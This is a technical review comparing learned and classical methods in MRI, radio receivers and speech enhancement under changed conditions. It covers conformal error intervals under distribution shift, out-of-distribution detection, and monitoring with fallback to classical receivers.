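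An image can lose small features and still score high on structural similarity, so the researchers also measured the error inside marked regions of 22 knee images with real abnormalities. The VarNet had the lowest error in those regions, and the classical method had the highest.

The second collection of knee scans had a different frequency resolution, to which the VarNet was particularly sensitive. Before making the comparison, the researchers manually increased the resolution of the VarNet's input so that the results would reflect only the other differences between the collections. A hospital that installed the VarNet without this correction would have seen a larger loss in performance than the published comparison suggests.

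### Why the two comparisons disagree

The studies differ mainly in what they changed. Yang and Yuan changed A and left the old version in the software. Darestani and colleagues changed the signal and the noise, but the software still had a nearly correct A, because the classical method and the VarNet both estimate the coil sensitivities from each new scan. The reconstruction therefore still used the measurements correctly. The VarNet's trouble with the new resolution fits this explanation, because the format of the measurements had changed in that test.

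The changes were also more severe in the camera tests than in the MRI tests. With a badly wrong A, all methods ended up at a similarly poor level, so those that started highest lost the most. The best networks had started 10.5, 8.6 and 3.8 dB ahead of the classical method on the three cameras. Under the milder changes in the MRI tests, a method could keep its initial advantage.

One study measured PSNR and the other structural similarity, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared directly, but the results don't contradict each other. A tester who wants to know whether a network is more fragile than a classical method has to test errors in A and changes in the patients separately, because the answer may differ between the two.

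### What training on varied conditions achieves

Developers often try to make a network robust by varying its training data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning or Modeling?*, measured the benefit in a simulated radio system that tracks a drone. The drone's signal reaches a base station through a reflecting panel with 100 elements, which can't record anything. The task is to work out the signal at all 100 elements from 16 measurements at the base station.

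The physical method assumes that the signal arrives by three paths, one direct and one off each of two reflectors at known positions. It searches for the drone position and path strengths that best fit the measurements. The alternative is a network trained on 5,000 simulated examples. When the physical method's assumptions were correct and the SNR was 20 dB, its squared error was 0.7% of the signal's power and the network's was 2.0%.

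When the drone's typical position moved by 0.4 metres, the physical method's error stayed at 0.6%, while the network's was 2.6%. But when the reflector positions given to the physical method were off by 5 cm, its error rose to 2.9%, higher than the network's. The network was unaffected because it never receives those positions, though a reflector that actually moved would change the network's input.

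Wu and colleagues then changed the radio channel by adding four weak paths and small errors in the response of each panel element. They trained a second network of the same size on the same number of examples, but with this mismatch at random strengths from zero to full. At full strength, the second network had an error of 3.40%, compared with 3.62% for the physical method and about 5% for networks trained without the mismatch. At 80% strength, the physical method still had a slightly lower error than the second network, 2.57% against 2.62%.

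Varying the training data cut the network's error by about a third without more examples or parameters. But the test mismatch came from the same family as the training mismatch, with the same type of extra paths and repeatable element errors. Wu and colleagues say the network's small advantage over the physical method is specific to this family and isn't guaranteed in unrelated environments. In 3GPP's terms, the network was trained on a mixture of scenarios that included the test scenario.

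Training Zeng and colleagues' denoisers on mixed doses improved results at higher doses without a noticeable loss at low ones. But it did not protect against a change of kernel, since the version that left fine noise in sharp images had also trained on mixed doses. A tester should therefore always change some condition that the developers did not vary in training.

Physical knowledge also matters less when the measurements are very noisy. At an SNR of −5 dB, the physical method's error was 93% of the signal's power, because it relied on a single position that was often wrong. The network's error was 49%, but a linear MMSE estimator using statistics from the same simulated examples had the lowest error, at 45%.

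A learned method can also remain more accurate than a classical one over a wide range of conditions. In *Robust Betatron-Tune Measurement from Schottky Spectra*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many times protons in a medical accelerator swing from side to side per lap. They gave a learned and a classical estimator the same preprocessed spectra, so any difference came from the estimators. On simulated data, the learned estimator was more accurate across the operating envelope. The classical one, however, needs no training data and runs on a single processor core. The real recordings came from a nearly steady beam, so they are a weak test of changing conditions.

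### Speech enhancement in unseen noise

Speech enhancement removes noise and other damage from recordings. According to *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026), most earlier work tested systems only under conditions that matched their training. The URGENT challenges instead require a single system that handles many kinds of damage. The 2025 edition covered seven, including background noise, wind and lost data packets. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) reports that the organisers supplied training speech in five languages and added Japanese to the final test, so no team could train on it.

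Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* that the winner among 32 entries was a discriminative system, which estimates the clean speech directly from the recording. Generative systems instead produce speech that is plausible given their training data. Listeners preferred some systems with a generative part to the winner, but the performance of purely generative systems could depend on the language spoken.

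Generative systems can produce speech that sounds good but changes the speaker's voice or words. *UniPASE* (2026) notes that one leading generative entry had the highest scores for sound quality but did much worse at preserving the speaker's voice and words. *Universal Speech Enhancement with Regression and Generative Mamba* (2025) describes a system trained only on English that came second in the blind test, then dropped to fifth after listeners' ratings. When a long stretch of speech was missing, the system filled the gap with natural-sounding speech that often contained the wrong sounds.

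*LIFT-SE* (2026) tests a newer generative system trained without examples of wind noise or damage from audio compression. On the 2025 test data, it had the lowest word error rate of the systems compared when speech-recognition software transcribed the output, but it preserved the speaker's voice less well than a discriminative system. These scores cover the whole test set, which also contains kinds of damage included in training, so they don't show how well the system handled the two new kinds alone.

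The comparison in *LIFT-SE* includes the unprocessed recordings, which are a useful baseline where nobody has run a classical method. All the systems scored well above these recordings on automatic ratings of sound quality. But two of them barely changed the word error rate, and the system that scored highest on one of the quality ratings had a very high word error rate.

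## Error intervals from calibration data, and how shift weakens them

Conformal prediction uses a system's errors on cases with known answers to put an interval around each new estimate, with a stated probability that the interval contains the true value. It works with any estimator, learned or classical, and needs no noise model. However, the guarantee assumes that the new cases arise under the same conditions as the known ones.

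### Building the interval

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The verifier sets aside n cases that played no part in training, runs the estimator on each, and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the interval's half-width is the error at position

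k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.2 and the new estimate is 1.3, the interval runs from 1.1 to 1.5.

The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. This is true if they are independent draws from one distribution. Ignoring ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value if the rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90%. This holds however large the errors are, so even a poor estimator gets a valid interval, though a wide one.

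Higher targets require more data. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the half-width is the largest error. With fewer cases, k exceeds n and the interval must be infinite.

### Coverage is an average

The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to each case or group. It would still hold if 90% of patients were adults and the interval contained the true value for every adult but for no child. A verifier who knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately, if each has enough cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (2025) does something similar for CT images by controlling the risk for each organ.

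Intervals for individual pixels have the same weakness. With 90% coverage, about 6,550 pixels of a 256 by 256 image can fall outside their intervals, and these could include all 25 pixels of a small lesion.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the interval's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, because 99 errors give only a rough estimate of the 90th percentile.

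*MRI Reconstruction Risk Estimation from Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test of error bounds for MRI reconstruction. A predictor trained on 32 MRI volumes estimated each scan's error from the course of its reconstruction. The researchers used 99 other volumes to turn these estimates into upper bounds intended to hold for 90% of scans. On 100 new volumes, the bounds held for 94%, or 92% when the predictor also used information from the end of the reconstruction. Both results are consistent with the 90% target, since chance could easily move them by 4 points. On average, the bounds were 73% as large as a single bound for all scans, or 62% with the added information.

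### What shift does to the guarantee

If conditions change after calibration, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The total variation distance limits the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the bound

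coverage ≥ 1 − α − (total variation distance)

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.15, the guarantee falls to 75%. Once calibration has fixed the half-width, the probability that the interval covers the true value can change by at most 0.15, because the distance limits how much the probability of any event can change. Actual coverage may be higher than 75%, and it can rise if the new conditions are easier.

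An engineer who knows that the distance is at most 0.05 can aim for 95% coverage to guarantee 90%. At a distance of 0.10, this approach requires a target of 100%, which makes the interval infinite.

Distances this small are rare for raw signals with many values. For 512 independent Gaussian noise values, as in the largest radio image decoder, increasing the noise power by 1 dB gives a distance of about 0.93. Yoo and colleagues' bound is then useless, although coverage may have changed only a little. Barber and colleagues prove that comparing the distributions of the errors is enough, and these are often much closer than those of the raw data. But measuring the errors under the new conditions requires correct answers from those conditions.

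Yoo and colleagues compare only the distributions of the estimator's inputs. They assume covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the correct answers doesn't. In the one-number example where the signal and noise variances changed but the distribution of the data didn't, the distance between the input distributions is 0. Yet a 90% interval calibrated before the change would contain the true value only about 41% of the time afterwards.

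### Reweighting the calibration errors

Researchers have proposed three main repairs, and each needs some extra information. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the first in 2019, for covariate shift. It gives each calibration error a weight equal to the density ratio

w(y) = (density of y in use) / (density of y in calibration)

and computes the half-width from the weighted errors. For example, suppose 80% of the calibration data came from slow phones and 20% from fast ones, but in use the split is even. Errors from slow phones get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and errors from fast phones get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If the calibration data contained no fast phones at all, the ratio for a fast phone would be infinite, and so would the interval. Reweighting can therefore correct for conditions that were rare in the calibration data, but not for conditions that were absent.

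Reweighting with the exact ratio returns coverage to the target. Engineers rarely know the ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell unlabeled recordings made under the calibration conditions from those made under the new conditions. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a recording an 80% chance of coming from the new conditions, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Errors in this estimate weaken the guarantee. In the one-number example, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so reweighting would leave coverage at 41%.

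### Assuming a limit on drift

Barber and colleagues' method is for changes of unknown form, such as gradual drift. It gives the calibration cases weights fixed in advance, typically larger for recent cases. If the data are independent, coverage falls below its target by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the distributions of the calibration cases and that of the new case.

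Suppose a receiver has errors from its last 1,000 blocks, and conditions drift by at most 0.0002 in total variation per block. With equal weights, coverage could fall as much as 20 percentage points below its target, so a 90% target guarantees only 70%. If each block instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the block after it, the loss is at most about 4 points and the guarantee is 86%. The weighted interval is less precise, because it is based on the equivalent of about 200 equally weighted errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage can become highly variable when this equivalent number is small.

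On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. But guaranteeing a given coverage requires someone to supply a limit on the drift. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), which uses weights that depend on the data, notes that the distances in its version of the bound can't be computed from a single data stream. A limit such as 0.0002 has to come from knowledge of how fast conditions can change, and a phone entering a tunnel would exceed it at once.

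### Adjusting the interval online

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that assumes nothing about the data but needs the true answer soon after each prediction. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents it, the method replaces the fixed α with a value that changes after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises α_t by 0.001. These changes balance only if one interval in ten misses.

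If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Because α_t can't drift away, the miss rate over T predictions differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + λ) / (λT)

For 10,000 predictions this is 0.9 percentage points. The result holds for any sequence of data, including one that a jammer has chosen.

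The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the intervals may miss many times in a row after a sudden change and be much too wide later. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing online methods as slow to adapt. A larger λ speeds up the reaction but makes the width less stable. Delayed feedback also slows the reaction, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that with long delays it can take a long time to see whether an adjustment worked.

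### Where the correct answers come from

A radio receiver can often check its demodulator's output within milliseconds by comparing it with known pilot symbols. The receiver should keep these pilots out of its channel estimate, because errors at pilots used in the estimate tend to be smaller than errors at data symbols.

Decoded data provide many more known symbols to check estimates against. Each 5G block carries a checksum, and a 24-bit checksum misses only about one random error in 17 million. If the checksum is valid, the receiver can treat the decoded bits as correct, encode them again, and compare the result with its original symbol estimates.

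Failed blocks can bias this feedback. Suppose 10% of blocks fail, and the interval misses in all of them. If the receiver uses only the decoded blocks to adjust its intervals to a 10% miss rate, the overall miss rate will be 19%. It can avoid this by counting every failed block as a miss until a retransmission reveals the correct bits.

With scanners, usually nothing later in the process reveals the true image, and repeating every scan at full length or full dose would defeat the purpose of shortening it or lowering the dose. A hospital could still collect complete scans from some patients and use them as a new calibration set. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests recalibrating in this way for each new domain. It also shows that the guarantee can fail when only the mix of diagnoses changes.

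### Tests on radio receivers

For symbols and messages, conformal prediction produces a list of candidates instead of an interval. The list contains every candidate whose score is within a threshold set by the calibration data.

Cohen, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to a neural demodulator trained on the pilots of each transmission. The simulated transmitter distorted its symbols, and the SNR was 5 dB. They first built lists by adding symbols until the network's probabilities for them totaled at least 90%. With few pilots, these lists contained the correct symbol less than 90% of the time, while the conformal lists met the 90% target. The pilots and test symbols shared a channel, so the experiment didn't test shift.

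Yoo and colleagues tested shift using a classical decoder for 8-bit Bluetooth-style messages. The decoder assumed ordinary Gaussian noise, but the simulated channel also had bursts of interference, whose presence, timing and length could differ between calibration and use. During a burst, the ratio of signal to noise plus interference dropped only from 1 dB to 0.3 dB. The ordinary conformal lists had a target miss rate of 10%, but they missed the correct message 15.1% of the time.

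Reweighting brought the miss rate down to the target. Yoo and colleagues estimated the density ratio with a network trained on other pairs of interference conditions, so they needed only a description of the new condition, not recordings from it. In the most successful version, this description gave the start and length of the burst, which a real receiver would have to measure. With a 15% target miss rate, the lists contained 1.19 messages on average, compared with 1.15 with the exact ratio. The covariate-shift assumption doesn't hold here, because interference also changes which message is most likely for a given received signal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the miss rate achieved in this simulation.

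They also tested a neural network that sorted real 5G traffic into four types with 82.2% accuracy. They calibrated it on data from phones in moving cars and tested it on stationary phones in residential areas. Ordinary conformal prediction again missed its target, while the reweighted version met it. With a 90% target, the reweighted version's lists of possible types contained 1.26 types on average.

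### A test on MRI reconstruction

*Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) gives bounds on a score that compares a reconstruction with the true image. A hospital can't calculate this score for a fast scan because it doesn't have the true image. In the experiments, a VarNet reconstructed fastMRI knee images, and a second network generated 32 plausible images from the same measurements. Scoring the reconstruction against each of these gave a cautious estimate of its quality, and correcting that estimate by a fixed amount found from the calibration data gave the bound. If the 32 images are unrealistic, the correction makes the bound looser but keeps it valid.

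Without shift, the bounds met their 95% target at all four scan speeds tested. Wen and colleagues then simulated a scanner that keeps measuring until the bound is good enough. They measured quality with DISTS, a score that agreed well with radiologists' ratings in an earlier study. The scans needed about a quarter of the full measurements on average, compared with half when every image had the same bound. But the bound held for only 93.2% of the images at which the scanner stopped. The guarantee applies to all images at a given speed, not to those selected because their bounds looked good.

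The shift test used the central slices of 70 knees for calibration, with a 90% coverage target and an eighth of the measurements, and then tested slices progressively closer to the edge. For PSNR, coverage fell below 90% only beyond the seventh slice from the centre. Coverage declined slightly for LPIPS, a score based on neural-network features, and stayed well above 90% for DISTS and structural similarity. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bound on one score will hold because a bound on another did.

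The shift was mild because all the slices came from the same collection, and some test and calibration slices came from the same knees. Wen and colleagues recommend recalibrating for a different anatomy, scanner manufacturer or field strength. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) warns that intervals for individual pixels become unreliable when the reconstruction network is confidently wrong, and *QUTCC* (2025) warns of misleadingly low per-pixel uncertainty for rare events and unfamiliar data.

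### Comparison with a Kalman filter's covariance

A Kalman filter calculates an error covariance at every step from its model, without calibration data. With Gaussian errors, a 90% interval extends 1.645 calculated standard deviations to each side of the estimate. In the one-number example with an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the half-width is 0.50. If the true noise variance is 1, this interval contains the true value only 41% of the time.

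Conformal calibration on data with the true noise would give a half-width of about 1.50 and restore 90% coverage. It can correct for a wrong model, provided the model is wrong in the same way during calibration and in use. If the noise variance rises from 0.1 to 1 after calibration, the conformal interval also has a half-width of 0.50 and only 41% coverage. Unlike the filter, it has no stated noise variance that an engineer could check.

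An engineer can divide each calibration error by the standard deviation that the filter reported for it, and calibrate the ratios. The interval then widens when the reported standard deviation grows, for example after a lost measurement. The same method works for learned filters with inaccurate covariances. But where the covariances are too large in some situations and too small in others, as in the Mercedes-Benz traffic study, coverage would be right on average but too low in the situations that produce the large errors. Successive errors from one run are usually correlated, so a simple calibration set should take one error from each of many separate runs.

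## Monitoring in operation and falling back to a classical method

Online interval methods adjust only after the true answer arrives, but a radio receiver has to act on each output before then. Many designs therefore add a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the learned component is still reliable. The monitor can check whether the input data or the network's internal values differ from those seen in training, whether a classical method gives a different answer for the same data, or whether an error is detected later, for example when a decoded block fails its checksum. If the monitor finds a problem, the system can switch to a simpler method, the fallback.

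A Kalman filter has a built-in monitor of the first kind, the innovation test, which compares each measurement with the filter's prediction. Most networks don't predict their inputs, so engineers have to build a monitor from the training data.

### Unfamiliar activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass to each other. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, most of them at Nokia, used activations to recognise unfamiliar radio conditions. They ran simulated signals through a version of DeepRx, recorded the activations of one layer, and estimated how the values in each part of that layer were distributed for each input. A clustering program then grouped inputs with similar distributions, and any new input that fitted no group counted as unfamiliar.

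Tuononen and colleagues tested the detector on a channel model with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, which was outside the network's training range. The detector flagged all but two of these inputs, whereas an earlier version of the method had accepted 15.6% of them. But it also flagged 21% of inputs from familiar conditions, compared with 8% for the earlier version. Tuononen and colleagues interpret this as better handling of uncertainty, but in a working monitor it would be a high rate of false alarms. If one input in a hundred were unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 22 would be correct.

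The test covered only one unseen setting. The activations depended mainly on SNR and much less on the phone's speed, so the detector could miss a phone that moves faster than any in the training data.

### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a program can learn to detect inputs from outside its training distribution. Roughly, detection is learnable if, with enough training data, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They derived a condition that every learnable case must meet and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

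A simple example shows the difficulty when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar ones all fall in one tenth of that range, but nobody knows which tenth. Someone who knew could flag that tenth and be wrong only 5% of the time. A detector trained on familiar inputs alone has to use the same rule in all ten cases. If it flags a share f of the whole range, its average error over the ten cases is

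½ · f + ½ · (1 − f) = ½

The first term is false alarms and the second is missed unfamiliar inputs. Every rule does only as well as a coin toss, and more training data of the familiar kind would not help.

The result would not hold if the unfamiliar inputs all lay above 1, because a detector could then flag everything outside the range seen in training and make almost no errors. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which, roughly, lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. Engineers who know which changes are physically possible can also build a detector for those changes.

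Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs will miss a change that doesn't alter the distribution of the data, such as the one that raised the error from 0.091 to 0.827 in the one-number example. It also can't determine whether an unfamiliar input will cause an error.

### Failed checksums and 3GPP's monitoring procedures

Evidence of error that arrives after the output avoids both gaps, because it concerns the output itself. In a radio receiver, the checksum provides this evidence for every block. If a receiver normally loses one block in ten and losses are independent, the chance of losing five in a row is one in 100,000, so a sudden collapse is obvious within a few milliseconds. An increase in the loss rate from 10% to 15% takes a few hundred blocks to detect. Base stations also commonly lower the data rate when blocks fail, to keep the error rate near a target, so a gradual decline in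 the neural network's performance may show up only as lower throughput.

A failed checksum doesn't identify the cause. A deep fade in the signal would cause any receiver to fail, so the monitor also needs a measure of how a classical method would have done on the same block.

Features such as beam prediction have no checksum, so under 3GPP's procedures the base station schedules additional reference signals and compares the measured result with the predicted one (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025, *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*). One metric for beams counts how many of the last N checks had at least one of the best measured beams among the predicted ones. For CSI prediction, Release 19 lets the phone report the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured channel directions. The additional reference signals take up transmission time that could otherwise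 carry data.

According to 3GPP, when a neural network runs on the base station's side, the base station calculates the performance metrics itself and doesn't tell the phone what it decides. When the neural network runs in the phone, the base station starts the monitoring and uses the results to decide whether to keep the current network, switch to another, or fall back to the non-learned procedure. Huang and colleagues propose leaving these quick decisions to the base station and giving retraining and replacement to a slower management system.

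Phones typically report channel state every 40 to 160 milliseconds. If each report came with one check, ten checks would take 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 12 to 48 metres in that time, so it may have left the conditions that caused the errors before the monitor has enough evidence.

Huang and colleagues also found that a performance monitor can miss a change of environment. They simulated CSI compression with a network trained for small street-level cells, then moved it to larger cells. The similarity score can rise after the move even with the original network, because the channel in the larger cells is simpler, so a monitor that triggers only when the score drops would leave that network running. Switching to a second network trained for the larger cells raised the score by about 10%. The researchers assumed that a suitable second network exists, so in terms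 of 3GPP's generalisation cases the experiment covers switching between two known scenarios.

3GPP finished the core of Release 19's radio work in 2025, and work on testing phones continues through 2026. Monitoring for two-sided CSI compression is still under discussion for Release 20.

### VERITAS: detecting a change, then comparing receivers

*VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) combines a check for unusual inputs with a classical receiver. A monitoring network with about 712,000 parameters turns the pilots from three radio frames (30 milliseconds) into a list of 256 numbers. If this list lies too far from the clusters formed by the training data, the system switches on the classical receiver and runs it alongside the learned receiver, DeepRx. A comparison program then estimates which receiver is making more errors, and if DeepRx is, retraining begins.

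The comparison is included because many changes in conditions do no harm. Soltani and colleagues trained their own copies of DeepRx in simulation. Copies trained at 18 to 20 metres per second still beat the classical receiver at lower speeds, but one trained at 0 to 2 metres per second did worse than the classical receiver at 4 metres per second and above. Training on long delay spreads also carried over to short ones, but a network trained on short delay spreads did worse than the classical receiver when the spread was 400 nanoseconds.

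The monitoring network detected changes of channel type and speed in at least 97% of cases. It detected changes of delay spread less often, and the paper gives two figures for this, 78% in the abstract and 69% in the conclusion. The 78% matches the result for 400 nanoseconds at the most sensitive setting, and the 69% is close to the average for 200 and 400 nanoseconds at the same setting. About 20% of familiar inputs also raised an alarm at that setting. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 5%, but detection fell to 38% at 200 nanoseconds and 60% at 400.

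The comparison program compares the receivers without the correct bits by counting each receiver's uncertain bits, which are those with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of being 1. It treats the receiver with more uncertain bits as the worse one. In one test at 20 metres per second and high SNR, DeepRx had 680,000 uncertain bits out of 4.5 million, compared with 6,000 for the classical receiver, and DeepRx did make more errors.

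This program correctly identified the worse receiver in 86 to 95% of frames on average, depending on the type of change. But at 20 metres per second and a signal level of 6 dB, it was wrong in every frame. DeepRx's bit error rate was then 1.4 percentage points higher than the classical receiver's. Soltani and colleagues consider this loss small, but they measured errors before decoding. Error-correcting codes tend to fail abruptly, so a difference of this size can determine whether a block is decoded correctly. The method also relies on the network assigning low confidence to wrong bits, so it could miss errors that the network makes with high confidence.

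The monitoring network uses far more computing than the classical receiver it switches on. Soltani and colleagues count 1.193 billion operations for every three frames for the monitoring network, and 0.009 billion for the classical receiver and the comparison together. Running both all the time would take less than 1% as many operations as the monitoring network and would remove the risk of missing a change.

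In VERITAS, Soltani and colleagues use the classical receiver for comparison and don't describe passing its output to the decoder while DeepRx is failing, so VERITAS isn't a fallback in the usual sense. They assume that retraining would need at least 300 frames (three seconds of signal) with known bits. Those bits are hardest to obtain when the receiver is failing. The retrained network would also need testing again, and the monitoring network needs retraining too.

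### Elnashar's 16 scenarios

Elnashar uses the classical receiver as a true fallback. His single-author preprint is detailed enough for readers to check several of its claims. The baseline scenario is a slow-moving phone using 16-QAM (four bits per symbol) and two pilot symbols per slot. Each of the other 15 scenarios changes one parameter.

| Outcome for DeepRx against the classical receiver | Scenarios |
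|---|---|
| Needs 0.9 to 2.0 dB less SNR | 3 (delay spreads of 30 and 100 ns; 200 Hz Doppler) |
| Tied | 10 |
| Needs about 2 dB more SNR | 1 (QPSK) |
| Loses every block from 4 dB upward | 1 (three pilot symbols) |
| Works where the classical receiver fails | 1 (500 Hz Doppler) |

The gains and ties are probably less precise than the stated 0.3 dB. Elnashar simulated SNRs 2 dB apart and interpolated the logarithm of the block error rate to find where it crossed 10%. All the values except 11.6 dB lie 0.2 to 0.5 dB above an even number. This pattern would arise if the error rate usually fell from well above 10% to zero within one step. Zero has no logarithm, so the software would have to substitute some small number, which would determine the result. In that case, the true crossing could be anywhere within the step. A reported gain of 2 dB could be close to 0 or close to 4, and methods reported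 as tied could differ by almost 2 dB. The results for the two extreme scenarios don't depend on this interpolation.

Elnashar describes DeepRx's failure with three pilot symbols as silent because the output had the right format, no numerical errors and normal confidence values. He contrasts this with 64-QAM, where the software stops with an obvious error because each symbol carries six bits and DeepRx has only four outputs per symbol.

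### Two rules for choosing a receiver

For each slot, Elnashar's rules select one of two lists of log-likelihood ratios. Each receiver produces one list, with one ratio per bit. A ratio's sign gives the bit's more likely value, and its size gives the confidence in that value. A ratio of 3, for example, means odds of about 20 to 1.

The disagreement rule compares the signs of the two receivers' outputs and uses the classical output if they differ on more than 5% of the bits. With three pilot symbols, the rule rejected DeepRx's output in 95% of slots on average, and the combined receiver reached a 10% block error rate at 6.4 dB, the same as the classical receiver alone.

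Despite that match, the combination lost some blocks. At SNRs from 8 to 18 dB, where DeepRx lost every block, the rule rejected 84 to 100% of its outputs. Where the rule accepted 16%, the combination must have lost at least 16% of blocks. The classical receiver lost none at 8 dB.

At 500 Hz Doppler, the classical receiver's bits were close to random, so the two outputs differed on many bits and the same rule often chose the classical receiver, which was the wrong one. The combined receiver's block error rate never fell to 10%. Disagreement between the outputs shows that at least one receiver is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one.

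Elnashar estimates the combination's block error rate at 500 Hz as

0.605 × 0.95 + 0.395 × 0.10 ≈ 0.61

Here 0.605 is the share of slots in which the rule chose the classical receiver, 0.95 is that receiver's error rate, and 0.10 is DeepRx's. But 0.605 is an average over all SNRs from −2 to 18 dB, including low ones at which neither receiver works, while DeepRx has an error rate of 0.10 only near 12.4 dB. At 12 dB, the rule chose the classical receiver in 32% of slots, which gives

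0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.10 ≈ 0.37

At 18 dB the share was 18%, which alone accounts for an error rate of about 0.17. So Elnashar is right that the combination misses the 10% mark, but his estimate of 61% is much too high for the SNRs where DeepRx works.

His second rule uses only the bits on which the two receivers differ and selects the output of the receiver with the higher confidence on most of them. The receivers' confidence values are on different scales, so the rule first divides each value by that receiver's median. For example, if DeepRx gives a bit a value of 6 and its median is 4, the scaled value is 1.5. If the classical receiver gives the same bit a value of 2 and its median is 1, the scaled value is 2.0, so the classical receiver has the higher relative confidence on that bit.

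The confidence rule worked at 500 Hz, where the combination came within 0.06 dB of DeepRx. The reason may be that the classical receiver's wrong bits were among its less confident ones. Elnashar's explanation, that a classical receiver produces small values when it has lost the channel, is less likely because dividing by the median removes any overall difference in size. With three pilot symbols, the rule partly failed because DeepRx was confident about many of its wrong bits.

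The table shows the SNR at which each design reached a 10% block error rate, including four other thresholds for the disagreement rule.

| Design | Three pilot symbols | 500 Hz Doppler |
|---|---|---|
| Classical receiver alone | 6.4 dB | Never |
| DeepRx alone | Never | 12.4 dB |
| Disagreement rule, threshold 1% or 5% | 6.4 dB | Never |
| Disagreement rule, threshold 10% | Partial recovery | Partial recovery |
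| Disagreement rule, threshold 20% or 50% | Never | 12.4 dB |
| Confidence rule | Partial failure | 12.4 dB |

No single threshold works for both scenarios. Elnashar also tried combining the two rules, but accepting DeepRx when either rule accepted it gave almost the same results as the confidence rule alone, and requiring both gave almost the same results as the disagreement rule alone. He suggests adding a different kind of evidence, such as a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

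For these two scenarios, a list of the pilot patterns covered in training would be enough. The software can send signals with unlisted patterns to the classical receiver and apply the confidence rule to those with listed patterns. The list wouldn't help with an unseen condition that the settings don't identify, such as a new kind of interference.

The loss of about 2 dB with QPSK occurred without a format failure or large disagreement. The disagreement rule switched to the classical receiver in only 2% of the QPSK slots, so the combination performed no better than DeepRx.

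In *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, Obeed and Jian (2025) at Huawei instead train a network to choose between a classical and a neural receiver based on the received block. The network can learn a more complex rule than a single threshold, but it is another learned component, so a verifier also has to test its choices under unseen conditions.

### Why a small correction can't repair confident errors

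Elnashar shows that keeping DeepRx's output and adding a learned correction can't fix confidently wrong bits if the correction is kept small to limit the damage it can do. A correction that changes each log-likelihood ratio by at most Δ can't reverse the sign of a ratio whose magnitude is greater than Δ. He sets Δ to ln 4, or about 1.39, so if a wrong bit has a ratio of magnitude 3, even the best possible correction leaves it at about 1.61 in the wrong direction.

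With three pilot symbols and high SNR, about 7% of DeepRx's bits were wrong by more than this limit, so no correction of the permitted size can bring the bit error rate before decoding below about 7%. That is too many errors for the code to correct reliably. Each block uses 16,224 transmitted bits to carry 10,504 data bits. If the wrong bits are randomly placed and the receiver gives them the same confidence as the correct ones, no code at that rate can be decoded reliably when more than about 6.6% of the transmitted bits are wrong.

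The argument covers only the sign of each bit, but the decoder also uses the confidence. A correction could reduce a wrong ratio from 1.5 to 0.11, which the decoder would treat as almost no information, and the code might then recover the bit from the others. So Elnashar's result doesn't prove that every bounded correction would fail to save the block. Switching receivers avoids the problem because it replaces the wrong ratios.

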